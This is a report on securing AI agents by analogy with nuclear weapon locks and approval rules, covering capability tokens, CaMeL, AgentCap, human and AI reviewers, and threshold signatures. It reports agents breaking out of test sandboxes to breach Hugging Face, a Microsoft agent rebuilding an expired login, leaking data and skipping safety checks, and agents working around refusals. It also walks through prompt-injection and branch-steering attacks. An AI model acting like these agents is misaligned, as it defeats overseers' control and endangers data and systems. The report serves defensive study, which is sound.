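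But some boundaries held. During the period METR's investigators studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring program, and there was no sign that they erased earlier entries in their transcripts, though they tried hard to do both. OpenAI's ordinary network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent later found an indirect route. OpenAI also says that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on these tests, and that if it had been, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

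The incident therefore shows that one boundary with a known weak point failed against agents of mid-2026. The claim about much more capable systems extrapolates from cases like this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, but notes that neither has an agreed scale. A growing gap does not by itself show that safeguards are inadequate, and nobody can say how skilled a system would have to be to defeat a given boundary. The claim is plausible enough to plan for, and there are three main replies to it.

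**Physical disconnection.** A computer with no cable or radio link cannot send data over a network, whatever flaws its software contains. This removes the largest class of escape routes, and nobody has to estimate how skilled the system is. But somebody still has to carry the results out, and copying a program that the system wrote onto another computer gives the system a way to reach that computer.

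Narrowing a system's output helps limit its reach. A system that may only answer yes or no to 100 questions can output at most 100 bits, or about twelve letters of text, which is far too little for a useful attack program. But it could do hardly any of the work companies want from agents, and one wrong "yes" could still be disastrous if the question was whether a nuclear attack had begun.

**Removing the hazard.** A boundary matters less if there is nothing dangerous behind it. Crews stored the nuclear material for some early nuclear bombs separately from the weapons. Similarly, an agent can't leak card numbers that a company has deleted, and no command can erase a backup disk in a locked cupboard. Where it is possible, removing the hazard is the most reliable protection, because it works equally well however capable the agent is.

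Its weakness is that owners can remove only their own hazards. Even if OpenAI had removed everything valuable from its test environment, the agents would still have found Hugging Face outside it. Anthropic concluded from its own incidents that advanced agents in places without sensitive information "nevertheless present a substantial threat on their own."

**Limits on competence.** If a sufficiently skilled system could defeat every boundary, the remaining option is not to build or run it. Osogami reports that Cohen and colleagues argue nobody should ever develop certain agents that can plan over long periods far better than people. The only specific test they suggest is the amount of computation used in training. Osogami objects that a training limit would miss the computation during use, which now provides much of an agent's reasoning ability.

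OpenAI applied a limit of this kind after the break-in. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, and it locked away the model's weights. At the end of August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company said it would slow the growth of capabilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up.

Limits on competence are a sensible backstop for systems that might defeat their boundaries, but those systems still need boundaries. A developer has to test a model to learn whether it is too skilled to run, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking such a test. The test environment has to contain the model before anyone knows how skilled it is, so developers need to build the environment for a more capable model than they expect.

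## Enforcing authorization outside the model

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon, so it works the same way regardless of the pilot's loyalty or state of mind. The closest counterpart for an AI agent is a check inside the database, payment system or laboratory machine that the agent tries to use. The agent can propose any action, but the resource won't carry it out until it receives proof of authorization.

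Many organisations rely on instructions to the model instead. A line such as "never pay a supplier who is not on the approved list" works only if the model follows it every time, and the model processes that line in the same stream of text as the emails and web pages it is working on. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites a large public competition in which hidden instructions fooled every frontier model tested at least some of the time. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that defences inside the model, which had seemed to stop nearly all attacks, failed more than 90% of the time once attackers adapted to them. A defence outside the model kept the attack success rate below 5%, though in a much smaller test.

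A check in the resource also applies to every request, wherever it comes from. After Grigorev switched on deletion protection, AWS would refuse to delete his database whether the request came from Claude Code, a Python script or Grigorev himself. But an agent whose credentials let it switch the protection off could do that first and then delete the database. Wiesner's 1962 review allowed for the same weakness by leaving open whether the officer next to the bomb would hold the code.

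### Nuclear devices and software counterparts

Several devices in nuclear weapons have counterparts in software, though none of the pairings is exact.

| Nuclear device | Software counterpart | What it guards against | Where the pairing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded lock (PAL) | A short-lived credential that the resource requires | Someone with a connection to the resource but no authorization | A thief needs the bomb as well as the code, but can often use a stolen credential from anywhere until it expires |
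| Unique signal | Approval of one exact action, signed with a key the agent cannot touch | Mistaking an error or an attacker's text for approval | The signal need not be secret, because accidents do not read manuals, but an agent could copy a known pattern |
| Environmental sensor | A check that the surroundings are as expected, such as that a server is a test copy | A permitted action in the wrong place | A missile's acceleration is hard to fake, but an agent may be able to edit the label that the check reads |
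| Weak link | Access that lapses when a monitor fails | Actions that nobody can see or stop | Heat melts a capacitor without any instructions, but a lapse depends on a program that may also fail |
| Limited tries | Lockout after several refused requests | Searching for a gap in the rules | A locked bomb stays locked, but someone may start a new copy of the agent with a fresh allowance |

A digital signature solves the copying problem in the second row. The approver's device uses a private key to compute a number from the exact text of the approval. Anyone with the matching public key can check that number, and the check fails if even one digit of the amount has changed. An agent can't produce a new approval by reading old ones. The system also has to reject any approval it has already used, or the agent could send the same one twice.

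*ToolFence* (2026) applies a similar restriction to payments. If a rule allows an agent to send money without specifying the recipient, the agent can pay anyone. ToolFence fixes the exact value of each sensitive field and accepts that value only once.

The weak link is the hardest device to copy well, because many useful systems lack the obvious safe state that a nuclear weapon has, which is to be inoperable. If an agent pays wages, cutting its access when a monitor fails might delay them by a day. If it controls a hospital's ventilation, cutting its access without a replacement could be more dangerous than leaving it connected, so the designers would need a simpler controller to take over.

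### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Stix and colleagues apply to agents the principle of *least privilege*, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as a way to limit the damage from errors and attacks. Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principle of requiring two keys, which different people can hold, and gave nuclear weapons as an example.

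*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool an agent can see as part of its standing authority. High-risk tools should appear only when the task needs them and someone has authorized their use.

Even under least privilege, a program can use the permissions it needs on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. A user with no right to change those records told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. The compiler was not malicious, and it needed its permission to do its job.

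An email assistant that obeys an instruction in an incoming message is also a confused deputy, because the sender uses the assistant's permission to read files and send mail.

*Capability tokens* (where "capability" means access, not skill) address the problem by combining the name of a resource with the right to use it. In Hardy's example, the user would have to give the compiler a token for the output file instead of typing its name. The user has no token for the billing file and cannot forge one, so the compiler cannot confuse the two files. A token holder can also pass on a weaker version, such as the right to read one folder for five minutes, but never a stronger one.

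Language models need more protection than compilers do, because a model may hold several authorization tokens and choose the wrong one after reading a hostile message. It could also use a token meant for the gas bill to pay a thief, unless something else fixes the recipient.

### One payment from proposal to execution

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, combine tokens with a check on where each important value came from. Their software sits between an agent and its tools, which it reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber and gives the account number in the request. Under their example banking policy, the payment goes through these steps:

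1. The agent proposes a payment, with a recipient, an amount and a stated purpose such as paying a bill. A wrapper around the payment tool intercepts the proposal.
2. A policy engine checks the agent. It must not be under restriction, and its trust score must be at least 0.8.
3. The engine checks the request. The tool must be on the list, the purpose must be one that the policy allows, and the recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's own words.
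4. The engine checks the session. The agent must already hold a valid token for reading the account balance, and must not hold any permission that the policy forbids combining with payments.
5. If every check passes, the engine signs a token for one payment within 30 seconds. Otherwise it refuses and records the reason.
6. A separate gateway checks the token's signature, expiry time and remaining uses, and that it belongs to this agent and this action. It then passes the payment to the tool and returns the result.

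If the agent has read a transaction record containing a hidden instruction to pay a thief, it may propose that payment as an ordinary bill. The engine refuses at step 3 because the thief's account appears only in untrusted text. The stated purpose adds little protection, since the model supplies it. The example policy requires a trusted source only for the recipient, so a hidden instruction could still change the amount. Whoever writes the policy has to identify every value that needs a trusted source.

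The software also limits an agent's attempts. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each refusal or abnormal result multiplies the score by 0.7. After two such results, the score is 0.39 and the agent loses permission to change anything. After three, it is 0.27, and the software cancels all the agent's tokens and confines it to a sandbox. Each normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. With these settings, one mistaken refusal would block payments until the agent had completed 79 normal actions. An attacker who could not steal money might still provoke refusals that stop a company from paying its bills.

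Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the software on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked versions. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.6% to 5.1%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points. With GPT-5.4, attack success fell from 33.2% to zero, and ordinary task completion fell by 7.2 points. Each check took less than a fifth of a millisecond.

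No successes in 949 attacks would suggest a true rate below about 0.3% only if the attacks were independent samples of real ones, and real attackers can study the policy and look for what it omits. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o used values that the policy did not check or text that it had not marked as untrusted. Others only tried to make the agent say something, which a check on tools cannot prevent.

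Policies can also be too strict by accident. A program that analyses AgentCap's rules found that no agent could delete a customer under a customer-service policy, because one rule required a certain permission for deletion and another forbade combining that permission with deletion. Errors like this are easy to miss when reading the rules one at a time, so it is worth checking a policy before use.

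AgentCap protects the bank account only if every payment goes through its gateway. An agent that found the bank password in a shared folder could log in and bypass the policy engine. If the bank itself required a signed approval for each payment, it would also block payments made this way, which is the advantage of enforcing authorization at the resource.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. CaMeL builds on a design by Willison that uses two language models. Suppose a user asks for some meeting notes to be summarised and sent to a colleague. The *privileged* model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.

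The *quarantined* model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who is allowed to see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check those labels against a policy, such as one that blocks sending private data to anyone not allowed to read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these labels as the "capabilities" in CaMeL's design. The labels are attached to the data, whereas a capability token is held by whoever wants to use a resource.

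If the notes contain an instruction to forward them to a stranger, the quarantined model may write an odd summary, but it cannot add a step to the program, so nothing goes to the stranger.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a small loss in exchange for a guarantee, but other tests have found larger ones. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own defence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its success on the banking tasks. The drop in task completion evidently depends on the model, how testers connect it and how many of the checks they use.

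CaMeL seems to lower task success less when the model is stronger. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks that teams of agents share. Giving each agent CaMeL, without the extra policy checks, lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step.

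### What CaMeL does not cover

CaMeL limits an agent to the steps in a fixed plan, but hostile text can still supply false information to those steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls one form of this *branch steering*. A plan for using a website might include "if a cookie notice appears, close it". An attacker can trigger that step by putting a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent will click it, as the plan allows, and go to the attacker's site.

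Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The agents' plans needed about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five in AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for many possible screens it would never see. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks. Policies are also much harder to write for these agents, since a click at the same point might log in, delete a file or open a malicious page.

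Agents that are each protected individually can still be unsafe together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a coordinator summarised the results, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. In the database, they hid an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the instruction as untrusted data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and sent the email.

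Across the five models, protecting each agent separately cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the attacks that still succeeded all crossed between agents in this way. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped those too. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which suggests that the benchmark's attacks are now too weak to show differences between defences on the newest models.

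The labels can also fail. Garby and colleagues describe a program that starts with a flag reading "rich" and clears it only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program never changes the flag, so CaMeL doesn't mark it as depending on secret data. A later step can then send an email whenever the flag is set, which reveals that the balance is high. They built an alternative and gave a computer-checked proof that it protects against such leaks. An agent using it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, and completed about as many of those tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off.

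CaMeL's policies are also limited to checking one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* points out that they cannot naturally express a rule about a whole run, such as requiring the agent to eventually cancel every booking it does not confirm.

None of this would have saved the DataTalks.Club platform. The old state file came from Grigorev's own computer and he approved the command, so there was no hostile text to keep out. CaMeL defends against attackers but does much less to prevent honest mistakes, while deletion protection on the database protects against both.

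### A year on Microsoft's production systems

Microsoft has described what it learned from a year of running Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. According to *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* (Jain, 2026), the company had more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services by March 2026, and they had handled more than 35,000 incidents.

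Four failures led Microsoft to redesign the system, and none involved an attacker:

- When its access token for GitHub, a site for storing code, expired during an early test, the agent read its own source code and rebuilt the login process. It asked a researcher to complete the login, then saved the new tokens for later.
- The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images. It sent the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
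- It found a password in a customer's code, repeated it when reporting the results of its investigation, and stored it in its memory along with a reminder not to use it.
- It was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in which the shutdown had been safe.

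Microsoft originally kept the agent's control software, credentials and generated code on one machine. It then moved the generated code and tools into a small virtual machine for each agent, with its own operating-system kernel and a network connection that blocks outgoing traffic by default. The agent can still install programs and change files there, but it can no longer read or alter the software that controls it. If it tried to send a screenshot to an outside service, the network would block the request.

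The agent's tools still need to log in to other systems, so Microsoft gives them a substitute for each credential. When `git`, a program for managing code, asks for a password, it gets a meaningless string called a handle. A proxy outside the virtual machine checks that the handle matches the current tool call, the destination and the permitted operation. It then replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request. Each handle works only once. A stolen handle would be useless, and an agent whose access had expired would have no login process to rebuild.

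This is the closest counterpart to a PAL in the company's design, because it keeps the code separate from the party trying to use it. It does not protect secrets that arrive as ordinary data, such as the customer's password. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes those secrets before they reach the model.

The failed shutdown was a different problem, because the agent used valid access to do the wrong thing. A software weak link would have withdrawn its permission to shut down machines when the logging service failed. For now, Microsoft lets the agent read freely, requires approval for every change and blocks deletions. It is building a separate guard to evaluate each action by what it does, what it affects and how current the evidence is, so that low-risk changes can go ahead without approval.

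Many people with different access rights share each agent, which creates the confused deputy problem on a larger scale. A junior user might teach the agent something that it later acts on in an administrator's session. Microsoft therefore sets the agent's tools, memory and credentials according to who is asking, before the model starts work. The agent never has more authority than that person, and may have less.

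The account is useful because it describes real failures in detail, including some that persisted after the redesign. The agent could still carry out a blocked action through a different tool, and an outside tool server expanded its capabilities after Microsoft had approved it. But Microsoft sells the product and gives no failure rates from before and after the changes, so the account is better evidence that the old design was unsafe than of how much safer the new one is.

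Microsoft's engineers argue that better models will make fewer mistakes, but that each mistake will do just as much damage. They also expect better models to be given more freedom to take low-risk actions, so their position is close to the combined view.

### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Critics have long objected that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the comparison to help. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics argue, among other things, that AI has uses across the whole economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match, partly because we learn something by working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Four differences matter most for locks.

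A PAL only has to stop people, because a warhead does not try to unlock itself. Bellovin lists those people as enemies, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies. An AI agent may try to get around its own controls, even without any hostile purpose, as Microsoft's agent did when it looked for a way around an expired token.

Designers can partly address this by keeping the keys and the checking program on a machine the agent cannot read or change. They can also keep the checking program small enough to test thoroughly or prove correct, much as Sandia made safety depend on a few strong parts. But a proof covers only the program and the assumptions behind it, so it does not rule out a flaw in the computer the program runs on. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in 2026 used a weakness in a service meant to help them work.

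Unlike a stolen warhead, stolen software can also be copied. This is a strong objection to putting the lock inside the model, because someone with a copy of the weights can retrain it to ignore its rules and then run as many copies as they have computers for. The objection is much weaker when the lock is in the resource, because even a thousand stolen copies of a model cannot produce a bank's signed approval. This defense fails when the danger lies in what the model tells people, because locks can then protect only the materials and laboratory machines those people would need.

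The systems worth locking are numerous and mostly privately owned. Kennedy could order locks for nuclear weapons that belonged to one government, and even so, some tactical weapons in Europe still had none in 1974. No one can order locks for every company's databases, payment accounts and factory controls, and many owners do not know what their agents can reach.

A few suppliers could add checks for many companies at once, because many companies use the same cloud providers and payment networks. A cloud provider that switched on deletion protection for every new database would protect customers who had never thought about it. Common standards could also help, but they do not yet cover enough. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note that MCP's authorization standard covers access to a tool server, but not the purpose of each call, the source of its values or forbidden combinations of permissions.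 Owners of older equipment may still have no easy way to add a check.

In daily use, the most awkward difference from a PAL is that agents have general-purpose tools. A PAL blocks the only path to arming a weapon, but a command line offers many ways to perform the same action, so a list of forbidden commands is easy to evade, as in the story of Codex deleting files with a Python script. Yet agents are more useful with a command line. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Microsoft's team replaced more than 100 narrow tools with two broad command-line programs because the agent had failed badly on problems the narrow tools weren't designed for.

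*INFUSE* (2026) tested narrow permissions on a command line by adapting CaMeL and Progent (which applies written rules to each tool call) to check commands before they ran. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks. The adapted Progent also cut the agents' success at their tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models with results. These findings suggest that reading a command is a poor way to predict what it will do, but the test used simplified versions of both systems and does not show that the full ones would fail.

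Checking an agent's requests is often easier than checking the code that makes them. When an agent writes a script to upload code, Microsoft's proxy needs to check only which server the request is going to and what it asks that server to do, not how the script works. The agent can run any command inside its virtual machine because the machine holds no real login credentials and Microsoft can replace it. This approach works well for requests to other systems, but a proxy that allows an agent to upload code to one project cannot detect whether that code contains a serious mistake.

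## Human approval of dangerous actions

A lock on a database can confirm that an approval is genuine, but not that the person who gave it understood the action. Limits based on the danger of what an AI system can reach depend on that understanding, because they leave decisions about the most dangerous actions to a human.

Reviewing takes time. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each:

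*1,000 × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds = 8 hours 20 minutes*

If only the most hazardous 1% need approval, the reviewer has ten actions to check, which takes five minutes at the same pace. Spending ten minutes on each would still take less than two hours. This saving in review time is the main practical argument for sorting actions by hazard. A share of 1% is realistic for some work, since only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy appeared irreversible.

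Sorting actions by danger can go wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a program that uses a language model to label tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When a rule banned one type of action, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. At those rates, a reviewer overseeing 1,000 actions a day would get about 48 requests, only eight or nine of them for hazardous actions. One or two hazardous actions would go ahead without review.

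Fixed rules avoid some of these errors. A bank that requires approval for every payment above $500 does not need a model to judge which payments are large. An agent's account of an action is a poor basis for deciding which actions need approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) warns that an agent's claim about where a request came from is not a reliable reason to skip approval.

Limiting what a system can reach also reduces the number of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Claude Code's permission prompts fell by 84% when Anthropic let commands run without approval inside a sandbox.

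### How carefully people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they give plans more thought than individual commands.

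To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Each worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

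The testers' own data was not at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with an automated reviewer. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with repetition reducing attention.

Yan's participants did much better. The 34 people, none with a software background, approved or denied all 18 actions of a simulated assistant, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. They blocked 59.6% of those seven. They had far fewer prompts to read, and each one described the action in plain language. Some of their approvals of out-of-task actions were reasonable. Thirty let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which did little harm. More worryingly, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

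Writing rules in advance did not help. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action before the day began, and blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the actions beyond the task that they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison was not fully randomized.

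A prompt can also fail to show what the user is approving. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine command, but it runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 cases, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some overlap. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

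### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error it causes: following bad advice, and missing a problem because the computer did not flag it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a flight simulation, some with a computer aid and some without one. When the aid failed to announce certain events, students using it responded correctly to only 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

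Wrong AI advice can mislead professionals too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding pictures of what the model had relied on barely helped, leaving accuracy 9.1 points below the level without AI.

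The size of the automation bias effect varies widely. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and many of the other studies used online workers who had little reason to check the advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An engineer who will have to repair the database may therefore review a deletion more carefully than a paid tester.

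Rare problems are hard to spot even without advice from a computer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Sorting actions by hazard saves time but does not solve this problem, because most of the hazardous actions a good agent proposes are correct.

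*Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on AI advice if they have to decide before seeing it. For a deletion, a reviewer could list the resources that should be deleted before seeing the command, then compare that list with what the command would delete. The extra effort is practical for ten actions a day but not for 1,000.

### One minute to decide

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile flying towards the battery. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms, and the Tornado did not respond to the signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself. If the battery's crew had waited,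 the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

In 2005 a US Defense Science Board task force reported that Patriot operations were largely automatic and that operators learned to trust the software. The crew had only a minute and almost no independent evidence for questioning the computer, so human approval added little protection. A longer delay was not an obvious remedy, because a crew under real attack might have died waiting.

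It is much less certain what led to the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes reports that cite American officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir makes the Maven system, which helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The company says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

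A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because several teams may have worked at once and planners may have chosen targets earlier. The public also doesn't know what the person who approved the strike saw. If the intelligence was out of date, a second officer checking the same records would probably have approved the strike too.

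### What a second approver needs

The nuclear two-person rule requires both people to be able to recognise a wrong step. A second approver for AI actions adds protection only if they have separate information and incentives, the power to refuse and enough time.

Grigorev's deletion of the DataTalks.Club platform shows why approvers need to know what a command will delete. He approved `terraform destroy` because he believed the record listed only duplicates. A colleague reading the same conversation with the agent would probably have believed it too, but would have seen the live database after asking Terraform to list everything the command would delete.

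Incentives can lead even a well-informed reviewer to do the job badly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that some skipped reviews under time pressure. A second approver should therefore have no stake in the project finishing on time. But an approver who cares only about avoiding blame may refuse everything, so managers need to count mistaken refusals as well as missed dangers. They also need to counter the problem Sagan described, in which each of two checkers may be less careful because they rely on the other.

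An agent must stop attempting an action once it has been refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a user denies a request. When Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks an action, it instructs the agent to find a safer approach and not to try to bypass the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the reviewer stops the agent and requests human input.

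Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, is stricter. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) adds that a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and that any violation of the code counts as a failure. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027.

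Giving an agent no credit for a task it completed by evading a person's refusal removes an incentive to evade. But it can be hard to tell a workaround from a legitimate alternative. For example, if a person refuses to let an agent delete files, archiving them respects the refusal, but overwriting them with blanks does not. Even with this rule, dangerous resources need their own access controls.

Approvers should have enough time to check the separate information. Thirty seconds is enough to read a command but not to inspect a database. If an action has to happen before anyone could check it, a second approval gives little protection, and the choice is whether to let the system act alone.

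### An AI model as the reviewer

An AI reviewer can read every command without getting tired. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that in commercial agents, AI review is often the only alternative to repeated approval prompts, and that users may have little or no control over it.

In Anthropic's version for Claude Code, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer with an argument, and text an attacker has hidden in those pages or files doesn't reach the reviewer directly. This restriction also means the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent asks to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up.

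The review has two stages: a quick filter flags suspicious actions, and the model then reasons about those more carefully. In Anthropic's early tests, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but also increased the number of dangerous actions that got through. Together, the two stages missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of these misses, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the code's history.

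In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, the AI reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 143. This is strong evidence that the AI reviewer is better than people who approve commands in a hurry, but weaker evidence that it is better than careful experts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Two reviewers may also make the same mistakes. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the AI reviewer missed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. Requiring approval from both the testers and the AI reviewer would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

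Two similar AI models could overlap even more in their mistakes, because they may have learned from the same data and been rewarded for the same answers. When Anthropic described the system, one Claude model was reviewing another's actions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared models from many developers and found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

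Using a reviewer from another developer may help less than it appears to. Giving the reviewer different evidence is a better safeguard, and for some hazards a simple rule is better still. Rejecting every payment above $500 doesn't require interpreting the user's consent, though it won't stop a fraudulent $400 payment.

### Shared control of large training runs

Training a large model takes months of planning, so the people who approve it can have more time and information than someone answering a permission prompt. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) discusses *multiparty control*, under which risky training could go ahead only if several parties agreed to unlock the computing power. It cites as a precedent permissive action links (PALs), which lock nuclear weapons until a code is entered. PALs are a good precedent for keeping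 those who hold a weapon from using it without authorization. But one official can hold a PAL code, so the rule requiring two people to launch a weapon is a closer precedent for shared consent.

A *threshold signature* can enforce such an agreement. In a two-of-three scheme, any two of three parties can produce a valid signature together, and none can produce one alone. Suppose the secret signing key is 42. A setup program chooses a random number, such as 17, and uses it to define a line:

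*y = 42 + 17x*

The developer receives 59, the line's value at *x* = 1. A regulator receives 76, the value at *x* = 2, and an independent auditor receives 93, the value at *x* = 3. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key, which is the line's value at *x* = 0. A single point is consistent with every possible key.

The parties can sign without revealing their shares. Suppose that signing means multiplying the key by a number calculated from the exact training plan, and that this number is 10. The correct signature is 420. The developer computes 59 × 10 = 590, the auditor computes 93 × 10 = 930, and anyone can then combine the two results:

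*1.5 × 590 − 0.5 × 930 = 420*

In this toy version, anyone could recover the key by dividing 420 by 10. Real schemes use enormous numbers and a kind of multiplication that nobody knows how to reverse in practice. As with other signed approvals, any later change to the plan would invalidate the signature.

Deciding how many signatures to require involves the same conflict as "always/never". Suppose each party wrongly approves a dangerous run 5% of the time and is unavailable to approve a safe one 5% of the time, independently of the others.

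| Signatures required | Chance that a dangerous run goes ahead | Chance that a safe run is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |

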